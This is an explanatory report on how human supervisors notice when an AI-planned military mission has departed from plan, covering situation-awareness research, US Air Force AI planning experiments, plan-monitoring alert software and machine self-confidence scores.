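# Helping operators see when an AI-planned mission has gone off plan: displays, alerts and explanations

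## What a supervisor of an AI planner needs to notice

Military staffs, and other organisations that run time-critical missions, have begun to hand part of their planning to software. An AI planner is a system that generates, ranks or revises plans, using search, optimisation, learned models or a language model. It produces one or more candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. Each sets out which aircraft go where, with which weapons, in what order, and who supports them. A human supervisor then accepts, rejects or changes the plan and watches the mission unfold. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, because the human sets the goals and steps in when necessary while the machine does the detailed work.

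Supervising an AI planner depends on noticing trouble in time. People are not very good at this, for reasons psychologists studied long before current AI systems existed. Designers have tried to help with displays, alerts and explanations. We need to know what a supervisor has to notice before we can judge these aids.

### Three levels of awareness

The supervisor needs what is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, gave the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the goal, and projecting what will happen next.

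In an invented air plan, a strike aircraft meets a tanker at 14:20, refuels, and reaches its target at 15:00. A jamming aircraft blinds the enemy's radar along the approach until 15:10. For the supervisor, perception is seeing at 14:05 that the tanker is still on the runway, with half an hour's flight ahead of it. Understanding is knowing that the strike aircraft cannot reach the target without the tanker's fuel. Projection is working out that the tanker will be 15 minutes late, that the strike will slip to 15:15, and that the jamming will have stopped five minutes earlier. The plan had ten minutes of slack, which is the delay a step can absorb before a later step fails, so the tanker's delay exceeds it by five minutes.

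A supervisor can have the first level without the other two. For example, a supervisor can see that a tanker symbol has not moved, as can everyone else in the room, and never think of the jamming aircraft.

There is also uncertainty at every level. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's review of the research, uses a model by Endsley and Jones that separates the sources of uncertainty. The data may be contradictory or old, as when the tanker last reported its position ten minutes ago. The software may have combined or classified the data wrongly, so that the symbol on the runway shows the wrong aircraft. The forecast may be wrong because of a headwind. The decision itself is a separate source of uncertainty, since a strike that arrives on time may still fail to do what the commander wanted. A single confidence figure on a screen can hide which of these is the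 problem.

### Three kinds of trouble

The late tanker is a departure from plan, which is a difference between planned and actual events that is large enough to matter to the goal. Most differences are too small to matter. If the tanker had been four minutes late, the mission would have gone ahead unharmed.

The AI planner may also perform outside its norm, the range of results that the supervisor expects from tests or past use. Suppose that nearly all its plans have worked so far, but today half would fail because the data contain an unfamiliar mix of naval and space forces. The map may still look normal, and the tanker may be on time. The National Academies committee gives several reasons to expect such changes in performance. Users apply AI systems in situations that the training did not cover, systems that learn can change after people have got used to them, and a system near the limit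 of its competence may be unable to detect this.

Supervisors can sometimes catch such a lapse by intuition. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the US Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for using AI on narrow tasks because people still have a fairly good intuition for what the results should look like. This intuition is an unwritten performance norm. It presumably weakens on bigger problems, where a planner offers the most help.

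A mission can also follow its plan exactly and no longer serve its goal. Suppose a strike is meant to protect a convoy. The convoy turns back, but the aircraft still hits its target on schedule at 15:00. A tool that compares events with the plan will find no difference. The supervisor has to compare the plan with the commander's purpose, which may be in a briefing document that the software was not given.

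Distinguishing these problems matters because they call for different responses. If a tanker is late, it often makes sense to ask the planner for a revised plan. If the planner is performing outside its norm, the same request may make matters worse. If the goal has changed, even an excellent revision of the old plan is wasted effort. The problems can also occur together. For example, cloud moving in over a target breaks the plan's assumption about the weather, and if the planner doesn't account for weather, the revised plan will have the same fault.

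### Why watching automation is hard

Experiments suggest that people who only watch a system notice less than people busy doing the work. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make route decisions in a simulated car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. They compared five arrangements: the participant decided alone; the system offered advice; the system chose a route and waited for consent; the system chose a route and went ahead unless the participant vetoed it; or the system did everything. The expert system then failed, and participants had to carry on by themselves.

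After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually, and intermediate levels of automation did less harm. The fully automated group could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from active to passive processing, because people who only watch do not have to work out what the facts imply, as they would if they were making the decision. The other usual explanation for poor recovery is loss of skill, which takes longer to develop than a laboratory session allows. The task was far simpler than a battle, so the study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a headquarters.

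Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness also fell and people performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. An AI planner is past that point because it selects actions.

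How the automation fails also matters. Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and colleagues tested this in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), with undergraduates who tracked the position and behaviour of vessels around a simulated submarine. Some had no automation, some had a low degree (help gathering and analysing information), and some had a high degree (recommended decisions). Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or began to give incorrect advice.

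When the automation disappeared, participants noticed and went back to manual work without much difficulty, whichever degree of automation they had been using. They also coped with incorrect help from the low-degree automation, but their performance suffered when the high-degree automation recommended wrong decisions. The dangerous failure was therefore the one in which recommendations kept arriving and looked the same as before. Both degrees of automation also worsened performance on a separate task that participants still did by hand. The participants were students with hours of practice at most, and trained submariners may do better. But a supervisor is in much the same position when an AI planner keeps producing courses of action that look tidy but are wrong.

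### Two errors, and two sorts of information

A supervisor can wrongly accept bad advice or wrongly reject good advice, errors that the research literature calls misuse and disuse. A study that reports only one of them is hard to interpret, because a supervisor can avoid misuse entirely by rejecting every plan, or disuse by approving every plan. A useful aid has to reduce one error by more than it increases the other.

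Some displays help people notice when an agent's advice is wrong. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), which the National Academies committee describes, participants received advice from a software agent through displays that showed progressively more information. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic facts about its plan raised correct use of the advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty mainly helped participants catch its mistakes, raising correct rejection by a further 14% but correct use by only 2%.

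The committee distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives the supervisor a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing, as part of situation awareness. In the tanker example, the display would show at 14:05 that the plan still depends on refuelling at 14:20. Explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic or factors behind a recommendation or action, such as why the planner chose this tanker rather than one based closer to the target.

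The two overlap, since a display can show reasons and an explanation can come before the supervisor decides. The difference that counts is when the supervisor has time to take the information in. In the committee's opinion, people in fast-moving operations will decide mostly on the strength of the display, while explanations will mostly improve their mental model of the system, and so their awareness the next time. Where there is time to read an explanation before choosing a plan, it can affect the decision directly. (A later family of displays, built on a transparency model that follows the levels of situation awareness, puts some of the reasons on the live screen.)

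There is decent evidence that transparency in general helps offset the harm of being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for this. But the studies showed people very different information and called all of it transparency, and the committee could not say which information is most valuable in real time. The committee also cites Miller (2021) for the view that people under fire will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system at all, so transparency has to come before the mission, in training and briefings, or afterwards in the debrief. Whether transparency helps during a mission probably depends on the tempo of the operation, and most of the experiments needed to settle this for military planning have not been done.

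### What AI planners do now

Planners of this kind are starting to be used outside the laboratory. According to *The Machine Staff*, published by War on the Rocks, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, a system that scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. Most public measurements come from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get two weeks to write tools for one narrow decision, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight, try the tools in simulation. The figures come from press releases and officers' remarks to reporters, which omit most of the detail about samples and scoring that a scientific paper would include.

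The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reports that the first round brought US and Canadian personnel together in Las Vegas. A photograph dates it to April 2025. The task was to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, from attack to rescue to resupply, according to MilitarySpot. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that the tools made decisions seven times faster than humans with no more mistakes, but gives no option count or validity percentage for the round.

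DASH-2, a July 2025 Air Force experiment, was about choosing the best available weapon system for a target, and officials have described its results differently. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, and were about as accurate as humans. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a similar account in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), citing a sixteen-fold gain in speed and software error rates "commensurate with human error".

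Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, was less enthusiastic. He told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", Breaking Defense reported.

The speed figures disagree, presumably because the sources timed different things. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a factor of 120, Breaking Defense arrived at about 400 by counting plans per second, and Ohlund said 16. The two accounts of quality could both be true, because human planners also make mistakes and no source gives the human error rate for the round. Henley does give an absolute figure for one vendor, saying that a single change to its algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Without the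 change, three in ten were invalid. At that rate, a list of 300 options would contain 90 invalid ones, although it is unclear whether this vendor was one of the two with the very long lists.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed such errors on a two-week schedule that left too little time to build in checks. A plan like that can look sound on a screen, with the weapon in range and the aircraft free. Even a supervisor who reads the display correctly has to understand how the sensor behaves in cloud, and connect that with the forecast, to reject the plan.

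Supervising an AI planner also takes expertise that the supervisor may not have. The simulation included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and space systems. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He welcomed the tools for suggesting options he would not have thought of, but those are the options he is least equipped to check.

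In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action, with operators from the US, Canada and the UK. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools generated them in under a minute and that the best tool reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, nonetheless called some outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

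The gap between 97% and 48% should be interpreted cautiously, and Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% is the score of one tool out of several, and neither article gives scores for the rest. That tool's developer had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents before the test.

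The human operators worked at a disadvantage. Most knew air operations, but the problems also covered other domains, and they had one hour to solve them. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material, and the performance data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures that battle managers know from their real systems. Organisers also deliberately put the operators under stress. They introduced weather by hand, as scripted closures and delays, so the round is a poor test of whether the tools had overcome the trouble with cloud. Ohlund said that none of the AI tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

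The results suggest that a well-prepared planner can beat tired generalists on unfamiliar problems by a wide margin and in a fraction of the time. They don't show how it would compare with specialists working in their own field. They also compare people planning alone with a machine planning alone, and the published results do not include how often operators caught the machine's bad plans or rejected its good ones. If 97% of plans are good, a supervisor would see a bad one about once in 33, rarely enough to encourage the passive watching that Endsley and Kiris described. When the planner offers ten options, rejecting a good one does little harm, but accepting a bad one could make the mission fail.

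In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi-decision"), which joined the three functions in one workflow. One tool recommends possible actions against a target, another ranks the capabilities suited to each action, and a third adds the supporting forces. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes Capt. Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in about that time. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had another week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis was ongoing and that initial trends showed a significant acceleration in decisions. Neither article gives a validity figure. Such a figure would be especially useful for a chain of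 tools, because an unsuitable weapon chosen in the middle step could reach the supervisor with supporting tankers and jammers already planned around it.

The latest round with published results was another DASH, in July 2026. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (U.S. Space Force, 2026), was posted on 8 September and gives no figures for speed, number of options or validity. It describes software that showed vendors and operators how each trial had gone immediately afterwards, and a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows researchers analysing operators' workload data. The scenarios had also changed. The rules of engagement shifted during the exercise, so a plan could become unacceptable even with every aircraft on schedule, and Ohlund said that some of the problems now have no perfect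 answer. For those problems, the share of "valid" plans will be much less informative than it was in 2025.

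## Stating what the plan expects and detecting departures

Software can detect a departure from plan only if someone has recorded what should happen. In the earlier air plan, a program that holds the 14:20 refuelling time can flag the late tanker. To warn that the strike will lose its jamming cover, the program also needs to hold the time the jamming stops and the fact that the strike depends on the jamming. Everyone in the headquarters may know these things even if no one has entered them into the program.

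Some programs flag unusual behaviour without using a plan. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) mentions a technique by Doyle that compares a sensor's readings with a record of its normal behaviour. But that record is also an expectation, and a person still has to work out whether an odd reading threatens the mission.

### What to record

Suppose a convoy is taking ammunition to a battalion on the far side of a river. It is due at checkpoint A at minute 30 and checkpoint B at minute 60. From there it needs 10 minutes to reach a bridge that closes at minute 75. A plan that software could check would contain at least the following.

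| What to record | Entry for the convoy | A report that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | A at minute 30, B at minute 60, bridge at minute 70 | The convoy reaches A at minute 38 |
| Positions | The route, and how far vehicles may stray from it | A truck is two kilometres east of the road |
| Resources | Ten trucks with enough fuel for the round trip | Two trucks have broken down |
| Intended effects | The battalion has usable ammunition by minute 90 | The ammunition is the wrong calibre |
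| Assumptions | The bridge is open until minute 75 and can bear the trucks | Engineers find a cracked support |
| Decision points | At B, the commander chooses between the bridge and a ford | The convoy passes B without a decision |
| Commander's intent | The battalion can hold its position overnight | The battalion has orders to withdraw |

Times and positions are the easiest entries to check because vehicles can report both automatically. Ammunition calibre is harder because someone has to open a crate to check it. Commander's intent is harder still, though staff can turn part of it into conditions that software can check, such as whether the battalion is still in position.

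The plan must also record how these entries depend on each other. If it doesn't link the convoy's arrival at A to its arrival at the bridge, the software can report that the convoy is late but not that the bridge will be closed when it gets there.

### How military doctrine handles it

Military staffs already make these comparisons, mostly by hand. The ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026) is a manual shared by the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, and the Army publishes it as ATP 5-0.3. It defines a variance as a difference between the actual situation and the one the plan forecast for that time or event. A variance can be a risk or an opportunity. For example, if the convoy reaches A ten minutes early, the commander may be able to use the extra time.

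The definition includes differences too small to matter. To separate these from real departures, the manual suggests that commanders and staffs set thresholds for success and failure where useful, based on an understanding of initial conditions. The staff writes down the questions it needs to answer, which doctrine calls information requirements, and chooses indicators that would answer them. Those that bear most directly on the commander's decisions are the commander's critical information requirements. For the convoy, one such question would be whether the bridge will still be open when the trucks arrive. Useful indicators would be the convoy's arrival time at A and the engineers' reports on the bridge.

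Indicators include measures of performance, which track whether the force has carried out a task, such as getting the convoy to its destination. They also include measures of effectiveness, which track whether the situation is changing as intended, such as whether the battalion can keep fighting. The earlier strike in support of a convoy that had turned back would score perfectly on performance even though it achieved nothing.

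Doctrine has varied in how much space it gives these measures. The US Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020) dropped its detailed discussion of them on the grounds that both are types of indicator, but the next edition, in 2026, added an appendix on them. The underlying practice is older. The US Army's *The Operations Process* (2012), since superseded, already treated assessment as continuous through planning, preparation and execution.

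Under the 2026 manual, staff officers who find a variance recommend a response, such as revising an assumption, moving a decision point or switching to a branch (an alternative that planners prepared in advance). They do much of this in working groups and regular briefings, which may suit a campaign lasting months but are far too slow for a battle in which position reports arrive several times a second.

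### Turning an order into something software can check

Wilkins, Lee and Berry, of the research institute SRI International, built "execution assistants", software that automatically compares incoming reports with a plan and alerts a human controller to trouble. They built one for Army small-unit operations, with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and one for a handful of unmanned ground and air vehicles.

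The Army already had a standard format for plans, the operations order, but soldiers write most of its entries as free text. Wilkins and colleagues put only parts of it into machine-readable form, mainly who commands whom, what each unit has to do, and how the units coordinate. They represented each unit's plan as a set of "missions", such as moving to a place or attacking by fire, some in sequence and others in parallel. Using Army field manuals and help from military experts, they identified 62 mission types and programmed 37.

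A move mission lists the unit, destination, route, formation, start and end times, and any contingency. The times come with a rule for reading them, such as "exactly at", "no later than" or "when ordered". An arrival at minute 25 breaks "exactly at minute 30" but satisfies "no later than minute 30".

Each type of mission also has its own checks, because even a unit's location can be hard to determine. Wilkins and colleagues give the example of a squad of ten due at a place called Objective Golf at 0700. Averaging the members' positions, the obvious method, can give the wrong location. If the squad is spread out around a curve in the road, the average may fall in a field where nobody is standing. If one soldier has stopped and his GPS is still transmitting, the average will also be wrong. How many soldiers need to be at Golf depends on the mission too, since one is enough to observe a valley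 but an attack may need all ten.

The Army version took several person-months of work, most of it acquiring and modelling this sort of knowledge. Even so, the assistant checked little beyond time and location. For example, it would not alert a commander that a unit had taken too many casualties to finish its mission.

### Comparing reports with the plan

The Army assistant received GPS positions for friendly units, sensor tracks for everything else, and messages that a mission had started or finished. A filter first removed reports that were irrelevant to the user's plan or had barely changed. In a 90-minute simulation, the filter passed on 13,000 of the more than 45,000 events it received.

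For each friendly position that got through, the assistant checked whether the unit was in danger from other friendly units and compared its position with the planned one. It also set timers for the plan's time limits so it could react when an event happened too early or missed its deadline.

This approach requires units to report their positions. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2001), whose work Wilkins and colleagues discuss, instead inferred what team members were doing from their observable actions, partly because older systems were hard to modify to send reports and partly because reporting places a heavy load on communications. Wilkins and colleagues had a better network and could attach GPS devices, so they used reports.

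They sorted the possible alerts into eight categories:

- Violation of a plan constraint: a unit is late or out of position, a resource is missing, or an action has not had its intended effect.
- Violation of a policy constraint: someone has broken a standing rule, such as a rule of engagement, or a team member is in danger.
- A new opportunity: an unexpected target has appeared, for example, and a better plan may be possible.
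- Adversary activity: sensors detect an enemy force that threatens the team or the plan.
- A projection: a violation, opportunity or enemy action is likely later, although the plan still works for now.
- A contingency: the conditions for a prepared alternative have arisen.
- A system problem: a data stream has stopped, or the assistant itself has a fault.
- A reporting requirement: something has happened that the user asked to hear about, which may simply be that the plan is on track.

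The categories generally need different checks and different responses. For example, friendly GPS positions are precise, while enemy tracks are highly uncertain because the people being tracked are trying to hide. Operators could not tell from any of the eight categories that an AI planner had started to produce worse plans, because they would need a record of the planner's own results.

### Slack and projection

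Suppose the convoy reaches A at minute 38, eight minutes late. A rule that alerts when a convoy is at least ten minutes late does not trigger. If the convoy then keeps to its planned pace, it reaches B at minute 68, still eight minutes late. The rule again does not trigger, and the drivers find the bridge closed at minute 78.

Projection finds the problem at A. The software takes the actual arrival time and adds the planned time for the rest of the journey, which is 30 minutes to B and 10 to the bridge:

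38 + 30 + 10 = 78

The convoy will reach the bridge three minutes after it closes at minute 75. The supervisor gets the alert at minute 38, early enough to ask the engineers to keep the bridge open or to tell the convoy to drive about 8% faster, which would save the three minutes.

The same calculation can be done in terms of slack. The convoy should reach the bridge at minute 70, which leaves five minutes of slack, so an eight-minute delay exceeds the slack by three minutes. Working backwards from the bridge, the latest safe arrival times are minute 65 at B and minute 35 at A. Software can calculate these limits before the convoy leaves and compare each arrival with them. An older system called Phoenix used a similar idea, the plan envelope, which is the range of progress within which an action can still succeed.

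Lowering the alert threshold from ten minutes to five would work for this convoy only because its slack is five minutes. With the same threshold, a convoy with half an hour to spare would trigger alerts over delays that don't matter, and one with two minutes to spare could miss the bridge without triggering any.

Projection requires a guess about the rest of the journey. The figure of 78 assumes that the convoy will travel at its planned pace after A, which is reasonable if it lost eight minutes to a puncture. But if mud has slowed it all the way, so that a 30-minute leg took 38 minutes, the remaining 40 minutes of planned driving would take about 51 at the same rate. The convoy would then reach the bridge at about minute 89, and driving 8% faster would not get it there in time. The cause of the delay therefore matters. The ALSSA Center likewise asks staffs to work out what caused a result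 and warns them about common biases in doing so.

More frequent reports would give earlier warning. If the convoy had been losing time steadily since it set off, its delay would have passed five minutes around minute 24, well before it reached A.

Wilkins and colleagues included projection in their categories, but their Army system did not yet project future failures, which they left for later work. Detailed projections over terrain took too much computing power, so the system reasoned about terrain only coarsely. With its default settings, it would have alerted the supervisor when the convoy was 30 seconds late at A, and the supervisor would have had to work out what the delay meant for the bridge. The robot version, however, projected a few seconds ahead to warn of collisions.

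### Deciding which alerts are worth giving

Simple rules flooded users with alerts in both settings, so Wilkins and colleagues distinguished the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps someone make a decision. An alert interrupts that person, so its value also depends on what else they are doing.

A supervisor organising a medical evacuation might gain little from an alert about a late truck, even if the information is useful. But a reminder of the bridge's closing time could be valuable just before the decision at B, though the supervisor may have known it for hours.

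The researchers used rules of thumb from military experts, rather than exact calculations of these values, to sort alerts into the Army's four existing priority levels. The top level, Flash, was generally for threats to life. The researchers argued that precise numbers from an inaccurate model can create a false sense of security.

The assistant had no direct measure of what the supervisor knew. It kept a history of past alerts, and the researchers assumed that people were aware of anything they had received an alert about recently. This history helped to prevent cascades, in which one late unit sets off alert after alert as it falls further behind. The default settings worked as follows:

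- A unit had to be 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position before the assistant considered an alert.
- After an alert, the assistant suppressed alerts of the same type about the same unit or threat for 120 seconds if it was friendly and 90 seconds if it was hostile.
- After 12 minutes an old alert stopped counting, because the supervisor might have forgotten it.
- An alert about an enemy force was repeated only when the force had become significantly stronger or closer.
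- The assistant merged related alerts about several small units into one about their parent unit.

Users could change these settings, and so could the plan. A tightly timed mission might reduce the 30-second limit to 10.

Friendly fire needed a separate rule because friendly units are often within range of each other. The assistant generally alerted only when one unit had crossed into the area the plan assigned to another and was within weapons range. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it would miss a unit that was inside its own boundary and facing the wrong way.

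The assumption that an alert makes the supervisor aware of the problem is a weak point. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere when the alert appears, suppression will hold back the next one for up to two minutes.

### How well the assistants worked

The researchers tested the Army assistant on data from a detailed military simulator. The main scenario lasted 13.5 hours, but only the last 90 minutes ran at high fidelity. The battalion's assistant issued 78 alerts, 73 of them in those 90 minutes, an average of one every 74 seconds. A company's assistant issued 36 alerts and a platoon's issued seven. Alerts appeared within two seconds of a new report, faster than the five seconds users had asked for.

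One sequence shows how a small departure can grow. At 07:58 the company's assistant reported that a platoon was 1,000 metres south of its route. At 08:05 the company's and battalion's assistants both issued Flash alerts because the same platoon had come dangerously close to a friendly unit. The company commander had seven minutes to correct the platoon's position, but the first alert gave no warning of the danger ahead.

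Staff at SRI and the project's two military experts judged that less than 10% of the alerts had too little value to issue, and that none of these was a Flash alert. They also concluded that the assistant had detected every important situation. These results are encouraging, but the judges were close to the project. The paper's acknowledgements describe the two experts as its primary collaborators and evaluators. The alerts also all came from a single scenario, and Wilkins and colleagues say that experts may differ in their preferences.

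An assistant could also do well on this test and still be poor at noticing a late convoy, because only five of the battalion's 78 alerts were about a unit being late or out of position. Fifty were about enemy forces nearby or on a likely approach route.

Wilkins and colleagues compare their figure with a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The comparison is loose because an unwanted alert can still be accurate. They had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts it takes to harm a typical user's performance. The evaluation did not measure whether commanders with the assistant noticed problems sooner or made better decisions than commanders without it.

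The robot assistant is better evidence that the method transfers to other settings. The team built the first version in about one person-week by reusing the Army code, then tested it in simulation and with two real robots pursuing two others. They report that the assistant caught all the important situations but give no rate of unwanted alerts, so the figure of under 10% comes only from the Army test.

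The robot tests also showed why each setting needs its own rules. A robot that is turning or waiting for a satellite fix can look stuck when it is working normally. A robot that loses sight of its target needs to react at once, but its operator may not need an alert if the robot finds the target again within a few seconds.

### Where the method fails

The most basic mistake is to leave an assumption unrecorded. If the planners took it for granted that the bridge would stay open, the software has no closing time to compare with minute 78. Similarly, when an AI tool proposed using an infrared weapon in cloud, as mentioned earlier, a monitoring program could have caught the problem only if the plan had listed clear sky as a condition for using the weapon. A partial remedy is to ask what would make each step impossible and to record the answers that someone can check.

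Plans also change by voice. According to the US Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), a commander and staff revise a plan through fragmentary orders, which change part of an existing order. Suppose the commander radios the convoy to skip B and cross at the ford, and nobody updates the software. The software will raise a false alarm that the convoy has missed B, and it won't alert anyone if the convoy is late at the ford. The Army assistant could drop one plan and start monitoring another, but someone had to send it the new plan.

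Missing reports are dangerous because they can hide departures from the plan. If the convoy's radio fails at minute 20 while it is on schedule, a program that keeps projecting from the last report will show it crossing the bridge on time. Wilkins and colleagues therefore treated silence as a reason for an alert. The Army assistant had an alert for units whose position was unknown, and the robot version issued one when a robot had not reported for five seconds. These alerts quickly revealed faults in the robots and their network. They are less helpful when an enemy is jamming communications and many units go silent together, and Wilkins and colleagues left monitoring over unreliable networks for future research.

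AI planners that use language models can write a fluent plan that contains nothing to check, such as "The convoy should cross in good time, using the ford if conditions deteriorate." This leaves out the deadline, what counts as deterioration, and who decides. A checkable version would be "Cross the bridge by minute 75. At B, the convoy commander switches to the ford if the projected arrival at the bridge is after minute 75."

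Army orders presented much the same problem in 2003, and Wilkins and colleagues solved it with months of modelling by hand. A language model could do some of this work by filling in fixed fields for times, places, resources and assumptions alongside the prose, and software could reject any plan that left a required field empty. But a model required to fill every field may invent a plausible entry. For example, if it invented a closing time of minute 85 for the bridge, a projected arrival at minute 78 would look safe even if the bridge actually closed before then. A person should therefore check the entries against the original orders.

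## Detecting when the AI planner is outside its normal performance

SRI's execution assistants compared events with a plan. To notice that the planner has started to make worse plans, a supervisor also needs an expectation of how well the planner should perform. That expectation can come from the planner's past record or from machine self-confidence, the system's own estimate of how likely it is to reach a stated result.

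An estimate of how likely the planner is to succeed means little unless someone defines success. For example, a planner may be almost certain to get the ammunition convoy across the river by nightfall but unlikely to do so by minute 75, when the bridge closes.

### What goes into machine self-confidence

In early work, experts assigned confidence values by hand to each situation a system might meet, according to Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*. The framework they helped develop, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, instead calculates the values from information the planner already produces. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide it into five factors. For the convoy, they would be:

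- Alignment with user intent: whether the planner understood the order. It may have saved fuel when the commander wanted speed.
- Model and data validity: whether the planner's picture of the world is accurate. Its map may include a road that is now under water.
- Solver quality: whether the planner searched well enough. In ten seconds it may miss a route that it would find in an hour.
- Expected outcome: how the plan is likely to do against the standard.
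- Historical performance: how similar missions went.

More computing time may fix a poor search, but it won't fix a misunderstood order.

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for only two factors, solver quality and expected outcome. To judge solver quality, designers run a slow, trusted planner on many practice problems and train a statistical model to predict how well that planner would do on a new one. The software then compares this prediction with the result from the fast planner being judged. Expected outcome is the more developed of the two factors and the one researchers have tested most with people.

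### Calculating an outcome assessment

The planner simulates its plan many times, with chance events such as punctures falling differently in each run. It gives each run a number, with higher numbers for better results. For the convoy, this could be the minutes to spare when it reaches the bridge. Suppose ten simulated runs give these results:

8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, −4, −16

The convoy crosses in eight runs and finds the bridge closed in two. The outcome assessment compares the average gain above the standard with the average shortfall below it. For a set of simulated runs, the formula of Israelsen and colleagues becomes:

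UPM = (sum of z − s over the runs where z is above s) / n

LPM = (sum of s − z over the runs where z is below s) / n

Score = (UPM^k − LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

Here z is the result of a run, s is the standard (zero minutes to spare), and n is the number of runs. UPM and LPM stand for upper and lower partial moment, terms from finance. The constant k sets how sharply the score changes when gains and shortfalls are nearly equal, and is 1 in this example.

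The eight good runs add up to 40 minutes, so UPM is 40/10 = 4. The two bad runs add up to 20 minutes, so LPM is 20/10 = 2.

Score = (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run beats it. At 0, gains and shortfalls balance. The score is not a probability. The convoy succeeded in 80% of the runs, but its score is 0.33 because one of the failures was so large.

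That weighting makes sense for something like fuel, where a bigger shortfall is worse. It doesn't suit the bridge well, because a convoy that arrives one minute after closing is as stuck as one that arrives 16 minutes after. If the worst run had missed by one minute, the score would have been 0.78, even though the number of crossings would have been the same. For a pass-or-fail standard, Israelsen and colleagues mention a version that uses only the probabilities of success and failure. It gives (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, whatever the size of the misses.

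A score of 1 can also be misleading. If the convoy crossed with ten seconds to spare in all ten runs, LPM would be zero and the score would be 1, the same as if it had crossed with an hour to spare. A display should therefore show the success rate and the worst results next to the score.

Some papers print the formula differently. When the score is written with an exponential, it needs the logarithm of UPM/LPM. A 2024 paper on robots, described below, omits the logarithm and uses a scale from 0 to 1. Its printed formula can't give a value below 0.5, but the paper reports confidence close to zero, so the formula was presumably misprinted.

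The method also needs a spread of simulated results. A language model that writes a plan as prose doesn't produce one, so someone would have to run the plan through a separate simulator, and the score would be only as reliable as that simulator.

### What people do with the reports

In a 2019 study by Israelsen, 255 paid online participants each made 40 decisions about whether to dispatch a delivery truck through a road network where a motorcycle gang might intercept it. Israelsen and Ahmed report that seeing either or both of the two developed factors had a strong positive effect on participants' scores, a weaker positive effect on their trust, and almost no effect on how long they took. But participants had only the reports, while a real supervisor would also have a map, a forecast and colleagues.

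Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. The 155 participants, recruited online, had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive the robot, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort. Most of the map was dark until the robot explored it. Debris could knock a self-driving robot into a neighbouring square, and a crater ended the task. Participants started each task with five bonus points and lost all five for failing, three for aborting, and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand.

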